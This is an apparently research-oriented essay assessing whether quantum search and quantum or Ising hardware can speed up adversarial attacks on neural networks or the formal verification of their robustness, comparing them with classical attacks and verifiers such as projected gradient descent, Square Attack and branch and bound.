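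One version of the algorithm works by counting. In the three-qubit example, only 101 makes the network fail. The classical computer simulates the oracle on all eight candidates and computes how many make the network fail, which is one. It then fixes the last bit at 0 and counts again. The answer is zero, so the last bit must be 1. Two more counts settle the other bits. A search over n bits takes about n simulations this way, whereas a quantum computer needs about √(2ⁿ) queries. A quantum computer can't use this shortcut because it can only sample from the state, not read the count directly.

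The difficulty is the time each simulation takes. Tensor-network methods, which compress a quantum state by exploiting weak links between its parts, work well if the qubits never become strongly entangled. Other methods work well if the circuit contains few Toffoli-type gates. If neither condition holds, one simulation can take as long as testing every candidate.

The complexity theorist Aaronson objected in *Of course Grover's algorithm offers a quantum advantage!* that this algorithm leaves the black-box setting, the only one in which anyone had claimed a guaranteed speedup. He wrote that researchers had always known a classical algorithm tailored to a particular function might do better. Alex Meiburg argued in a comment on the post that the circuits this algorithm can simulate efficiently generally belong to problems that classical methods already solve easily.

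Aaronson's main counterexample is Circuit SAT, the problem of finding an input that makes a given logic circuit output 1. Classical and quantum algorithms both have access to the whole circuit, but no known classical algorithm is even slightly faster than brute force in the worst case, while Grover's algorithm takes about √(2ⁿ) steps for a circuit with n input bits. For 3-SAT, a more restricted logic problem, classical algorithms take about 1.3ⁿ steps for n variables, fewer than the roughly 1.41ⁿ steps of a plain Grover search.

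In a reply that Aaronson published in *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*, Waintal said that anyone who claims a speedup must now show that the particular circuit is hard to simulate. He later accepted Circuit SAT as a candidate for a real speedup and suspected the disagreement was about words. The 2024 version of the paper has a milder title and states that Grover's algorithm would still be asymptotically faster for some problems.

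Aaronson has the stronger theoretical argument, and Stoudenmire and Waintal concede most of it in their revision. The practical claim was never really in dispute, and Aaronson answered the point about error correction with "no duh". Stoudenmire and Waintal estimate that an 80-bit search on a surface-code machine would take hundreds of years, and a 100-bit search over a thousand times longer.

For neural networks, the counting algorithm is probably not much of a threat to the quantum search. The version that depends on having few Toffoli-type gates can handle roughly 80 of the simpler T gates, and a standard Toffoli uses seven of them. Even the small digit classifier's forward pass uses about 50,000 Toffoli gates. Every hidden neuron also depends on every pixel, which suggests strong entanglement, though nobody appears to have measured it for a trained network. But the complexity that makes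 the oracle hard to simulate also makes each quantum query slow. An oracle of 14 Toffoli gates, the largest with which the quantum search could beat a thousand cores within two weeks, is close to what Stoudenmire and Waintal think a supercomputer could simulate.

Classical searchers usually exploit the problem's structure rather than simulate a quantum circuit. Reeves and colleagues point out that Minecraft players already have a way to do this. The players treat the observed positions as constraints on the random-number generator's arithmetic and solve for the hidden state without testing every candidate. Similarly, attackers who have a neural network's weights can use gradients to guide their search for adversarial inputs.

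## Does quantum search beat the attacks that already exist?

For nearly all networks, quantum search does not beat existing attacks. Grover's algorithm takes the square root of the number of tries that a blind search would need, but attackers don't search blindly. If they have the network's weights, they follow gradients and usually succeed after the equivalent of a few dozen runs of the network. Without the weights, a few hundred ordinary queries are often enough. Quantum search could beat these attacks only where failures are extremely rare and the network's output gives no clue about where to find them.

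### What a gradient attack costs

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls projected gradient descent the standard benchmark for testing defences. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, letting each of an image's 3,072 colour values change by up to eight steps out of 255.

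1. The attacker starts from a random point inside the budget.
2. The computer runs the network forwards and calculates the loss.
3. It then works backwards through the same calculation, a method called backpropagation, which gives the slope of the loss for all 3,072 values.
4. It moves each value two steps up if its slope is positive and two steps down if it is negative.
5. It pulls any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed one.
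6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times and checks the label.

Each repetition replaces the current image z with Π(z + α·sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient, α is the step size and Π brings the result back within the budget.

The backward calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, so each repetition takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the network. Mądry and colleagues used 20 repetitions in their hardest CIFAR10 test, which is equivalent to about 60 evaluations. Projected gradient descent cut the accuracy of a network with ordinary training from 95.2% to 3.5%.

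This is the colour-image budget from earlier, where a Grover search for a single failure takes about 2⁶²⁷⁸ queries. A fairer comparison assumes that many failures exist. Sixty evaluations allow 30 Grover rounds, which are enough to find a failure if about one change in 1,500 fools the network. Random changes usually fool it far less often than that.

As a simplified example, suppose every colour value affects the loss equally and the budget is twice the minimum needed to make the network fail. If each value moves up or down by the full budget, the network fails when at least three quarters of the values move in the harmful direction. Random moves achieve this about once in 10¹⁷⁶ tries, so Grover's algorithm would need about 10⁸⁸ rounds. By contrast, one backward pass gives the harmful direction for all 3,072 values.

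### Why a few gradient steps are enough

Real networks are more complicated than this example, but theorists have shown that many behave similarly over short distances. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that gradient descent with small steps finds close adversarial inputs for most ReLU networks with random weights, if each layer is smaller than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that one step is enough for random two-layer networks, including very wide ones.

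Their argument starts with an input of d numbers whose length is about √d. The sign of the network's output determines the label, and the output and its gradient both typically have size around 1. The gradient hardly changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d, so the network is almost linear near the input, and a step of roughly constant length along the gradient changes the output's sign. For a CIFAR10 image, √d is about 55, so the step is around 2% of the image's length, give or take a constant factor. A step in a random direction would have to be about as long as the image itself, because random directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient.

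*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends it to other types of neuron. All these theorems assume random weights, so they may not hold for trained networks. As Bubeck and colleagues point out, developers can train networks to resist one-step attacks, but multi-step attacks still succeed against them, and theorists have yet to explain this fully.

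### An attack that only sends queries

An attacker who sees only confidence scores can still use them to guide the search. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with faint vertical stripes of random colour. It then shifts the colours in a random square to the limit of the budget and queries the network again. If the correct label's lead over its closest rival has shrunk, it keeps the change, and otherwise it discards it. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on.

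They tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset, with at most 10,000 queries per photograph. Each colour value could change by up to 5% of its range.

| Network | Attacks that failed | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16-BN | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A photograph given to ResNet-50 has about 150,000 colour values. Even if each value could only move fully up or fully down, a Grover search for a single failing combination would take about 2⁷⁵⁰⁰⁰ queries. Square Attack needs 73 queries on average. That is enough for 36 Grover rounds, which could find failures that occur about once in 2,100 random tries. On VGG-16-BN, the first set of random stripes fooled the network on at least half of the photographs, so a quantum search would have nothing to speed up for those photographs. Square Attack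 also works through an online service that returns scores, where a quantum computer cannot query the network in superposition.

### How much do these attacks miss?

Neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest successful perturbation, so a quantum search could still be useful if the attacks often missed it. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran seven attacks, including projected gradient descent and random noise, on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR10. For each image, they compared the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack with the true minimum, which they computed with an exact solver.

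A fast version of this pool, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, overestimated the minimum by an average of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR10. A slower version overestimated it by 4.09% and 2.21%. So even a perfect quantum search for the smallest perturbation could have improved the average result on these networks by only a few per cent.

The networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 weights because the exact solver couldn't handle larger ones. Marro and Lombardi also left out the images for which the solver failed to confirm a minimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR10. These may have been the hardest cases. The attacks did somewhat worse on defended networks. In the slower CIFAR10 test, their average overestimate was 1.7% with ordinary training and 3.6% with adversarial training.

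Brute force alone works poorly, as the random-noise attack shows. With 8,000 draws, its smallest adversarial perturbations on CIFAR10 were on average 13 times as large as the true minimum, compared with 1.2 times for projected gradient descent. With 200 draws, they were 17 times as large. For a roughly linear network, the size should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, which fits both figures well. Grover's algorithm roughly squares the number of draws a tester can search with the same amount of computation. By this rule, it would reduce the average from 13 times the true minimum to about 9 times.

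### Attacking is easier than defending

Another result from Marro and Lombardi may help explain why attackers so often defeat new defences. They show that finding an adversarial input, that is, one harmful change, is NP-complete for ReLU networks, extending an earlier theorem by Katz and colleagues. Robust training requires finding weights for which no harmful change exists, and they show that this is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, even with only one training image. Theorists generally believe that even a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly couldn't solve every problem in Σ₂ᴾ efficiently. Like other such proofs, this one concerns the worst case.

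Quantum search would still leave the defender with far more work than the attacker. With W possible settings of the weights and N possible changes to the image, a brute-force search takes the attacker about N tests and the defender about W × N. Quantum search reduces these to about √N and √(W × N), so the defender needs about √W times as many tests as the attacker, and W is enormous for any real network.

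A defender can shift the harder problem to the attacker by checking inputs as they arrive. In a scheme that Marro and Lombardi call Counter-Attack, the defender attacks every incoming image and flags it if a small change alters the network's answer. If the defender uses an exact attack, each check is NP-hard, but finding a larger perturbation that gets past the check is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

### The best-defended networks

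Better training has made image classifiers harder to attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network on adversarial inputs, and it kept 45.8% accuracy under their 20-step attack, although its accuracy on clean images fell to 87.3%. By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had reached about 74% accuracy against a suite of attacks that includes Square Attack (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*).

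For the images that survive, researchers usually don't know whether an adversarial input exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered, with no outliers. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out isolated peaks in the loss that gradient methods don't find. If one start in a billion led to such a peak, 100,000 restarts would almost certainly miss it. Amplitude amplification would need about 25,000 rounds to find it, each containing two runs of the whole attack.

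Defences for language models have done worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attempts succeeded, so amplification could add almost nothing.

### Could a quantum computer speed up the gradient attack?

Jordan's *Fast quantum algorithm for numerical gradient estimation* (2005) shows how to estimate an entire gradient with one query. The computer prepares a superposition of many points close to x and rotates the phase of each point in proportion to the function's value there. The function is nearly linear close to x, so the phase changes at a steady rate along each axis. A quantum Fourier transform, the operation that finds the repeating interval in Shor's algorithm, then reads off all these rates at once. A classical computer that can only evaluate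 the function needs one evaluation at x and one more for each variable, or 3,073 for a CIFAR10 image.

But an attacker with the weights can use backpropagation, which computes the same gradient with about as much computation as three evaluations, however many variables there are. Jordan's algorithm needs superposition access, which in practice also requires the weights. Almost anyone who could run it on a network could therefore run backpropagation on a graphics card instead.

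Backpropagation fails on networks built from abrupt steps, such as the binarised digit classifier, because the slope is zero almost everywhere. Measuring slopes over longer distances instead would take 785 classical evaluations for an MNIST image. Jordan's quantum method might need only one or two evaluations, but each quantum gate takes about 515,000 times as long as a classical clock cycle, based on timings from Babbush and colleagues.

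Later work made the quantum method more precise without changing this comparison. In *Optimizing quantum optimization algorithms via faster quantum gradient computation* (2019), Gilyén, Arunachalam and Wiebe studied functions whose values are available only as limited phase rotations. For sufficiently smooth functions of d variables, their method needs about √d/ε queries, where ε is the permitted error in each component of the gradient, and they prove that this is close to optimal. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 variables, so √d alone is about 55.

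*No quantum speedup over gradient descent for non-smooth convex optimization* (Garg, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proves that a quantum computer can't always reduce the number of gradient steps for one broad class of problems. These problems involve convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. If the function's slope is at most G and the search starts within a distance R of the minimum, gradient descent comes within ε of the lowest value after about (GR/ε)² steps, whatever the number of variables. A quantum computer can solve the standard hard examples in about GR/ε queries, but Garg and colleagues constructed others on which it needs about (GR/ε)², the same as gradient descent. A network's loss isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks directly, but it does rule out a general-purpose quantum replacement for gradient descent that always takes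 fewer steps.

### How a better classical rival shrinks the advantage

A problem from computer arithmetic shows what happens to Grover's speedup when the classical method is better than brute force but still slow. To round sin(x) correctly to a fixed number of binary digits, a computer must calculate some extra digits, and a few inputs need unusually many. *The table maker's quantum search* (Morrison and Kourtis, 2026) uses Grover's algorithm to find how many digits the worst input needs.

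Testing all the n-bit inputs between one power of two and the next takes 2ⁿ evaluations classically and about 2^(n/2) with quantum search. For large inputs to functions such as sine, however, the best classical algorithm takes about 2^(0.8n) steps, and a method without a full guarantee takes about 2^(0.676n). At n = 53, brute force takes about 95 million times as many steps as quantum search, but the faster classical method takes only about 640 times as many. For smaller inputs, another classical method takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so quantum search has no advantage.

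Quantum hardware is slow enough to turn even the remaining advantage into a disadvantage. Morrison and Kourtis estimate that one quantum query takes tens of milliseconds, under assumptions they call very generous. In spring 2026, Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann solved the problem on ordinary computers in about four hours for each power of two. A quantum computer would need queries about a hundred times faster to match that.

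Morrison and Kourtis suggest that a single quantum search over all 1,024 powers of two could match the classical total of two weeks if each query took hundreds of milliseconds. This seems to be a slip. The search needs 2.39 billion queries, so to finish in two weeks, each could take only half a millisecond. At ten milliseconds per query, the search would take nine months.

The same arithmetic applies to adversarial inputs. With the timings of Babbush and colleagues, a quantum search becomes faster than brute force on one processor core at about 270 billion candidates. If a classical attack needed only N^0.676 tests for N candidates, that threshold would rise to about 10³², and the break-even time for an oracle of 100 Toffoli gates would grow from 2.4 hours to about nine million years. If the classical attack needed √N tests or fewer, the quantum search would never be faster. Projected gradient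 descent needs far fewer, because its number of steps hardly depends on N.

### Rare failures with nothing to follow

A useless gradient doesn't by itself give quantum search an advantage, because other classical attacks may still work. Some defences flatten the loss around each image, which stalls gradient attacks. This is called gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one such defence, logit squeezing, on MNIST. Projected gradient descent from a single start left the network with 70.6% accuracy, and 10,000 restarts reduced this to 5.0%. One run of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left the network with 2.6% accuracy after at most 20,000 queries.

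Amplitude amplification could in principle cut the 10,000 restarts to 157. At 40 gradient steps each, these would take about 19,000 evaluations, about the same as the limit for Square Attack, but on a far slower machine.

Quantum search needs a network whose scores give no warning of a failure either. One example would be a network that misbehaves only when forty particular pixels match an exact pattern, if its scores stayed flat until the last pixel was right. An attacker with the weights might still find the pattern by studying them or by running a complete verifier, a program that proves whether a failure exists. Morrison and Kourtis note that few practical problems are known to lack structure that classical methods can exploit. Their main example is the search for an encryption key, where users can defeat Grover's algorithm by choosing a longer key. Someone who hides a failure in a network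 can likewise use a 200-pixel pattern, which Grover's algorithm would need about 2¹⁰⁰ rounds to find.

Quantum search also helps only when failures fall within a narrow range of rarity. On the small digit classifier, it beats a single core only if failures are rarer than one in 270 billion, but in a year it could only find failures as rare as about one in 3 trillion. If the classical search uses a thousand cores, there is no rarity at which a quantum search would win within a year.

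## Can quantum hardware help prove that no adversarial input exists?

Nobody has yet used quantum hardware to prove a network robust faster than an ordinary computer can. The quantum annealers and similar machines that researchers have tried propose candidate solutions. A candidate can expose a failure, but no number of candidates can prove that the network has no failures. An error-corrected quantum computer could in theory speed up the proof itself, but only by reducing the number of steps to about the square root of what an ordinary computer needs.

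Verification is still a more natural use of quantum computing than attack. An attacker needs only one input that fools the network and usually finds it within a few gradient steps, while a verifier has to rule out every perturbation within the allowed budget. Because verification is NP-complete, every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### How classical verifiers work

A verifier for ReLU networks splits the problem into cases by which neurons are on or off, instead of trying every input. A neuron outputs 0 when it is off and passes its total through unchanged when it is on. Within each case the network is a linear function, and a standard method, linear programming, quickly finds the worst input. A network with 40 hidden neurons has at most 2⁴⁰ cases, whereas changing each pixel of an MNIST digit by at most one shade gives about 2¹²⁴³ possible images.

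A verifier never needs to check most of these patterns. Suppose the input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the network has two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). The correct label's score exceeds its rival's by a margin of 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, and the network fails if the margin drops below zero. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least −0.5, which doesn't rule out a failure. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases, with the first neuron on or off. If it is on, x is positive, h₂ is 0, and the margin is at least 0.5. If it is off, h₁ is 0, and the margin is again at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust.

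This method is called branch and bound, and calculating each neuron's range is called bound propagation. Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, h₁ never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and h₂ never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 for every x in that range. If better bounds let a verifier stop after 20 levels of splitting instead of 40, the number of cases falls from about a trillion to about a million. That is as large a gain as a quadratic quantum speedup.

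Some verifiers never split and instead push a simple shape containing all the allowed inputs through the network, then check whether every output in the resulting shape has the right label. Fraunhofer IKS's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* describes this approximate approach as faster than exact verification but sometimes unable to confirm that a robust network is robust. *Quantum Robustness Verification* tested both kinds of method on 100 MNIST digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range. The exact method certified 80% of the digits and took 0.14 seconds on average, while the approximate method took 0.006 seconds but certified only 24%.

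The strongest classical tools combine both approaches, running bound propagation on graphics cards for many branches at once. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Competitors receive networks and properties, and must prove each property or produce a counterexample within a time limit. None of the quantum and Ising proposals below includes a comparison with α,β-CROWN.

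### A tiny network as a QUBO

Annealers accept problems in a format called quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation, or QUBO. The user writes a formula in which each variable is 0 or 1 and no term multiplies more than two variables together. The machine then searches for the 0s and 1s that minimise the formula's value, called its energy. Physicists know the same problem as the Ising model, in which magnetic spins take the values −1 or 1.

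The format doesn't allow separate constraints, so the user has to turn each one into a penalty. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) does this for networks whose signals and weights take only two values. The method is easiest to follow on a single neuron that takes three pixels as input and outputs their majority value.

Let the original pixels be 1, 1 and 0, so the neuron outputs 1. The variables τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ record which pixels the attacker flips. After the flips, the number of pixels that equal 1 is (1 − τ₁) + (1 − τ₂) + τ₃. In binary, this number has two digits, and the first digit is the neuron's output. The attack succeeds if the first digit is 0, so the number must equal its second digit, a, which is 0 or 1. The QUBO counts the flips and adds a penalty for breaking this rule:

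H = τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + λ(2 − τ₁ − τ₂ + τ₃ − a)².

With λ = 2, multiplying out gives

H = 8 − 5τ₁ − 5τ₂ + 11τ₃ − 6a + 4τ₁τ₂ − 4τ₁τ₃ + 4τ₁a − 4τ₂τ₃ + 4τ₂a − 4τ₃a.

The lowest of the 16 possible energies is 1. The machine can reach it by flipping either the first or the second pixel and setting a to 1, and either flip changes the neuron's output. Flipping nothing breaks the rule and gives an energy of at least 2. With λ = 1, however, flipping nothing would also have an energy of 1, and the machine might return it as a solution. Singh and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments but found that the lowest-energy solutions still satisfied all the rules. They checked those solutions by running the network.

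Now let the original pixels be 1, 1 and 1, and allow at most one flip. The neuron is robust, because two 1s are still a majority. With a similar penalty for exceeding the budget, the lowest possible energy is 3, whereas an adversarial input would have an energy of 1. Proving robustness therefore means proving that no setting reaches 1. A machine that returns an energy of 3 a thousand times has not proved this, because it might have missed a lower-energy setting every time. This problem has only five variables, so a person can check all 32 settings by hand, but a problem with a hundred variables has about 10³⁰ settings.

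### Annealers on binarised networks

A quantum annealer puts its qubits into a lowest-energy state that is easy to prepare, and then gradually changes the forces between them until they match the QUBO. If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the qubits, they end in the lowest-energy state of the QUBO. But the time needed can grow exponentially with problem size, and real machines are noisy, so the user takes thousands of samples and keeps the best.

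Singh and colleagues compared a D-Wave quantum annealer with three classical solvers on a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. The network had three hidden layers of three neurons each. The attacker could flip up to 15 of an image's black-and-white pixels. The QUBO had 113 variables and 1,273 constraints.

| Solver | Hardware | Constraints satisfied | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
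| D-Wave annealer | Quantum | 356 | 0.72 seconds |
| Fujitsu Digital Annealer | Classical, special-purpose chip | 1,273 | 0.37 seconds |
| Simulated annealing | Classical, ordinary computer | 1,273 | 3.6 seconds |
| Gurobi, a commercial optimiser | Classical, 64-core server | 1,273 | 61 seconds |

Despite its name, Fujitsu's machine uses no quantum effects. It flips bits in parallel on an ordinary silicon chip, with some randomness to help it escape poor solutions. The D-Wave machine was the only quantum one and the only one that failed. Its figure is for the best of 5,000 samples. Singh and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to sparse wiring, since a D-Wave qubit connects directly to only a few others, but nearly all the variables in these problems interact. The user therefore has to represent one variable with a chain of qubits, which quickly uses up the available qubits. On the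 D-Wave model in *Quantum Robustness Verification*, 5,760 qubits can represent at most 177 fully connected variables.

The classical algorithms also handled larger problems. For a ten-class network that takes full MNIST images as input, the QUBO had 2,235 variables and over a million constraints. The free energy machine, an algorithm that gradually adjusts the probability of each bit being 1, satisfied every constraint, whereas Gurobi and simulated annealing each violated two. The setting favored an attacker, because up to 128 of 256 selected pixels could change and the network classified only 66% of clean images correctly.

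Singh and colleagues conclude that such results "can correctly tell if the BNN is robust or not", where a BNN is a binarised neural network. Their experiments support only half of this claim. Every fully satisfying solution was an adversarial input, which showed that the network was not robust. None of the tests proved that a network had no adversarial inputs. Gurobi can prove that a solution is the best possible, but in the larger tests they stopped it early to save time.

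They also did not compare the solvers with direct attacks on the network. The two-class network is so small that a processor core could probably run it in about a microsecond. At that speed, the core could test over 300,000 sets of flips in the time the Digital Annealer took.

### Learning from imperfect solutions

A solution that breaks some constraints can still contain a working attack. Most of the variables in the QUBO only record what the network computes, so errors in them may not invalidate the attack. In *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore extract the flips from each near-optimal solution, apply them to the image, and run the network to see whether its classification changes. Singh and colleagues do not report doing this with D-Wave's best sample, which might have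 fooled the network despite its 917 broken constraints.

Their machine is a design for a classical chip that does its arithmetic inside the memory holding the QUBO. Annealing needs randomness to escape poor solutions, and the chip gets it by lowering the memory's supply voltage until some stored bits flip at random. As the voltage rises again, fewer bits flip and the solution settles.

In tests on six problems with 2,000 samples each, the design produced more successful attacks than simulated annealing on two problems and fewer on four. Across all six, it succeeded 3,474 times and simulated annealing 3,068 times. Two of the three target networks classified only 16% and 56% of test images correctly, when guessing between the two classes would get about half right.

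Vadlamani and colleagues estimate that the chip would be 178 times faster than a workstation processor and use 1,538 times less power. They projected these figures from an earlier chip that planned delivery routes, assuming that each number in the QUBO fits in eight bits. The attack counts come from higher-precision runs, so nobody has yet shown the projected speed and the reported success rate together.

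Using a QUBO solver this way is a reasonable method of attack, but it cannot prove that no adversarial input exists. The solver only proposes flips, and running the network shows whether they work. The method should therefore be compared with existing fast attacks rather than with verifiers.

### HQ-CRAN divides the proof between two machines

HQ-CRAN, the hybrid algorithm in *Quantum Robustness Verification*, aims to prove that no adversarial input exists. It uses Benders decomposition to split the problem, giving the on-or-off choices to a quantum machine and the rest to a classical one.

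1. The classical computer takes a pattern of on and off neurons and solves a linear program for the worst margin.
2. The solution also yields a cut, an inequality that limits how low the margin could be for other patterns.
3. The quantum machine receives all the cuts so far as a QUBO and looks for the pattern with the lowest margin they allow.
4. The classical computer tests that pattern, and the process repeats until the two machines' values for the margin meet.

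If they meet at a positive number for every rival label, the network is robust on that input.

The QUBO needs one variable for each neuron whose state is uncertain. It also has to write the margin in binary. If u_c and u_t are the highest possible scores for the correct label and its rival, and ω is the precision, the margin takes at least

1 + ⌈log₂(1 + (u_c + u_t)/ω)⌉

qubits, where the brackets mean rounding up. Scores that add up to 20, with a precision of 0.1, require nine qubits. Each cut needs further qubits of its own, so the problem grows as the algorithm runs. The Munich team behind HQ-CRAN slowed this growth by choosing stronger cuts and discarding old ones. On D-Wave, with at most five cuts kept, the QUBOs averaged between 37 and 93 variables, depending on the network and the perturbation budget.

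The networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The algorithm did best when a classical computer solved both parts of the problem. In that setup, it certified 73% of digits at the 8/255 budget, compared with 24% for the approximate method and 80% for the exact method. It took an average of 9.39 seconds, 67 times as long as the exact method.

Quantum hardware did worse than simulated annealing. The team counted a result as correct if its margin did not exceed the true one. At the smallest budget, 1/255, D-Wave's results were correct for 73% of digits on an adversarially trained network, compared with 96% for simulated annealing. At 8/255, the figures fell to 11% and 17%, which the team attributes to a limit of 15 rounds. These errors are serious because they can make a vulnerable network look robust. Benders decomposition gives a safe lower limit only if the QUBO solver finds the true minimum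 in each round, and an annealer cannot guarantee this.

The team also tried a 65-qubit IBM machine, running an algorithm called QAOA, in which a classical computer repeatedly tunes a short quantum circuit. They tested one image, and the algorithm did not converge. It started with about 28 qubits and needed 13 more per step, so the fourth step would have required 67. D-Wave's hybrid service came close to the right answer within six steps on all ten images tested, but the service uses a classical search to break up the problem and sends only part of it to the quantum chip.

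The team presents HQ-CRAN as a proof of concept and hopes that better hardware will bring a polynomial speedup, though running times would still be exponential. Fraunhofer IKS, where two of the paper's five authors worked, is more optimistic. It publicly describes verification as a promising way to demonstrate a quantum advantage, but the experiments give little support for that yet.

### Smaller encodings and an optical machine

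More recent work tries to fit larger networks onto Ising machines. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) numbers the segments of each neuron's response curve in binary instead of giving each segment its own variable. For a ReLU network with 96 hidden neurons, this reduces the number of binary variables from 192 to 96. However, HQ-CRAN already used one variable per ReLU neuron, so this is a saving only over the less efficient encoding that uses two.

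Binary numbering does reduce the number of variables for smooth response curves, which have no natural segments. Li and colleagues enclose such a curve between a staircase below it and another above. If the margin is positive even in the worst case the staircases allow, the network is robust. If the result is unclear, narrower steps give tighter limits, and Li and colleagues prove that fine enough steps always settle the question unless the true worst-case margin is exactly zero. For a digit classifier with 64 steps per neuron, numbering the steps in binary reduces the variables from 3,072 to 288.

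They also improved the cuts. If no input could switch a layer's neurons on and off in a proposed pattern, Helly's theorem in geometry implies that some group of at most n + 1 neurons in that layer already makes the pattern impossible, where n is the number of inputs to the network. A cut can then exclude every pattern that contains the same conflict. On a banknote classifier with four inputs and 24 hidden neurons, such cuts reduced the total running time by a factor of 13.4. Gurobi solved the QUBO's part of the problem in this test, so the gain came entirely from better classical mathematics. The guarantee weakens as inputs are added. In an MNIST classifier, which has 784 inputs, a conflict could involve up to 785 neurons.

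Li and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Beijing QBoson Quantum Technology, tested a physical Ising machine that represents spins by pulses of light. Physicists disagree about how much quantum effects contribute to such machines' results. The test used a small neural network that classifies iris flowers from four measurements. When the network had ReLU neurons, the machine identified the same vulnerable inputs as an exact solver. With smooth neurons, it was off by one input at one perturbation budget.

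The optical machine took between 1.8 and 12 milliseconds per problem. Gurobi took up to 1.2 milliseconds on the original problem, but on the QUBO version it usually failed to finish within five seconds. Translating the problem into a QUBO therefore made Gurobi thousands of times slower. Even if an Ising machine solves a QUBO faster than Gurobi does, as Fujitsu's did by a factor of 168, Gurobi may still be faster when given the original problem.

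Even with the improved cuts, Li and colleagues' algorithm can prove a network robust only by showing that no untested pattern satisfies them. An Ising machine can keep finding such patterns, but when it finds no more, an exact solver still has to confirm that none remain.

### What a failed Grover search proves

Unlike annealers, Grover's algorithm has a known limit on its chance of missing a failure. In the twenty-pixel problem, the twenty attempts described earlier have at most a 0.3% chance of missing a failure if one exists. With 72 attempts, that limit falls to about one in a billion, but the search takes about 37,000 rounds, or 74,000 runs of the network's circuit. An ordinary computer needs 1,048,576 runs to test every combination, but finding no failure then proves that none exists.

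Slow gates cancel this advantage at forty pixels. The error-corrected machine described earlier would need about 38 million rounds for 72 attempts on the small digit classifier. At 17 seconds per round, that would take about 20 years, though known schedules would shorten this severalfold. One processor core could test all the combinations in about 14 months.

The one-in-a-billion figure also holds only if the quantum computer works. If a fault stopped the oracle from flipping signs, the search would return random harmless inputs, just as it would for a robust network. Testers could guard against this by planting a failure in a copy of the network and checking that the search finds it, but they would still have no record for anyone else to check. Classical branch and bound can produce a list of cases with a bound for each, which a separate program can verify.

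### Speeding up branch and bound itself

The most promising quantum method searches the classical verifier's tree of cases. *Quantum walk speedup of backtracking algorithms* (Montanaro, 2015) showed how to detect a solution in a tree of T cases and depth n with about √(Tn) steps, where a classical search may have to visit all T cases. The method uses a quantum walk, which spreads amplitude along the branches and detects a solution by its effect on how the amplitudes interfere.

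Verification fits this method well. At each point in the tree, a subroutine calculates a bound on the margin and closes the branch if the bound is positive. If the subroutine finds an adversarial input, it marks the case, and otherwise it chooses the next neuron to split. The quantum computer therefore still benefits from good bounds, which a Grover search over all on-or-off patterns would not use. When the network is robust, a classical verifier has to close every branch, so the common objection that a classical search can stop early by luck doesn't apply.

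In 2019, Montanaro extended the approach to branch-and-bound algorithms, which look for the best solution. *Universal Quantum Speedup for Branch-and-Bound, Branch-and-Cut, and Tree-Search Algorithms* (Chakrabarti, Minssen and colleagues, 2022) covers searches that stop early. If the classical search visits Q cases and finds its solution at depth d, the quantum algorithm takes about d√Q steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gain is large only when Q is much greater than d².

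These speedups require an error-corrected machine that can compute the bounds with a reversible circuit. They are also relative to a classical search that explores the same tree. A classical verifier can reuse a conflict found in one branch to rule out others, which is harder when the branches are in superposition. If this makes its tree much smaller, the classical verifier may need fewer steps than the quantum search.

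Slow gates are again the larger obstacle. Under the assumptions used earlier for error-corrected machines, each quantum step takes about 515,000 times as long as the same calculation on one processor core. For a tree of depth 40, √(Tn) quantum steps would take less time than T classical ones only if the tree had more than about 10 trillion cases. If a core needs one millisecond to calculate each bound, both machines would take more than 300 years on a tree that size. Dividing the cases among a thousand cores would raise the threshold by a factor of a million.

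## Can a quantum computer measure how often a network fails?

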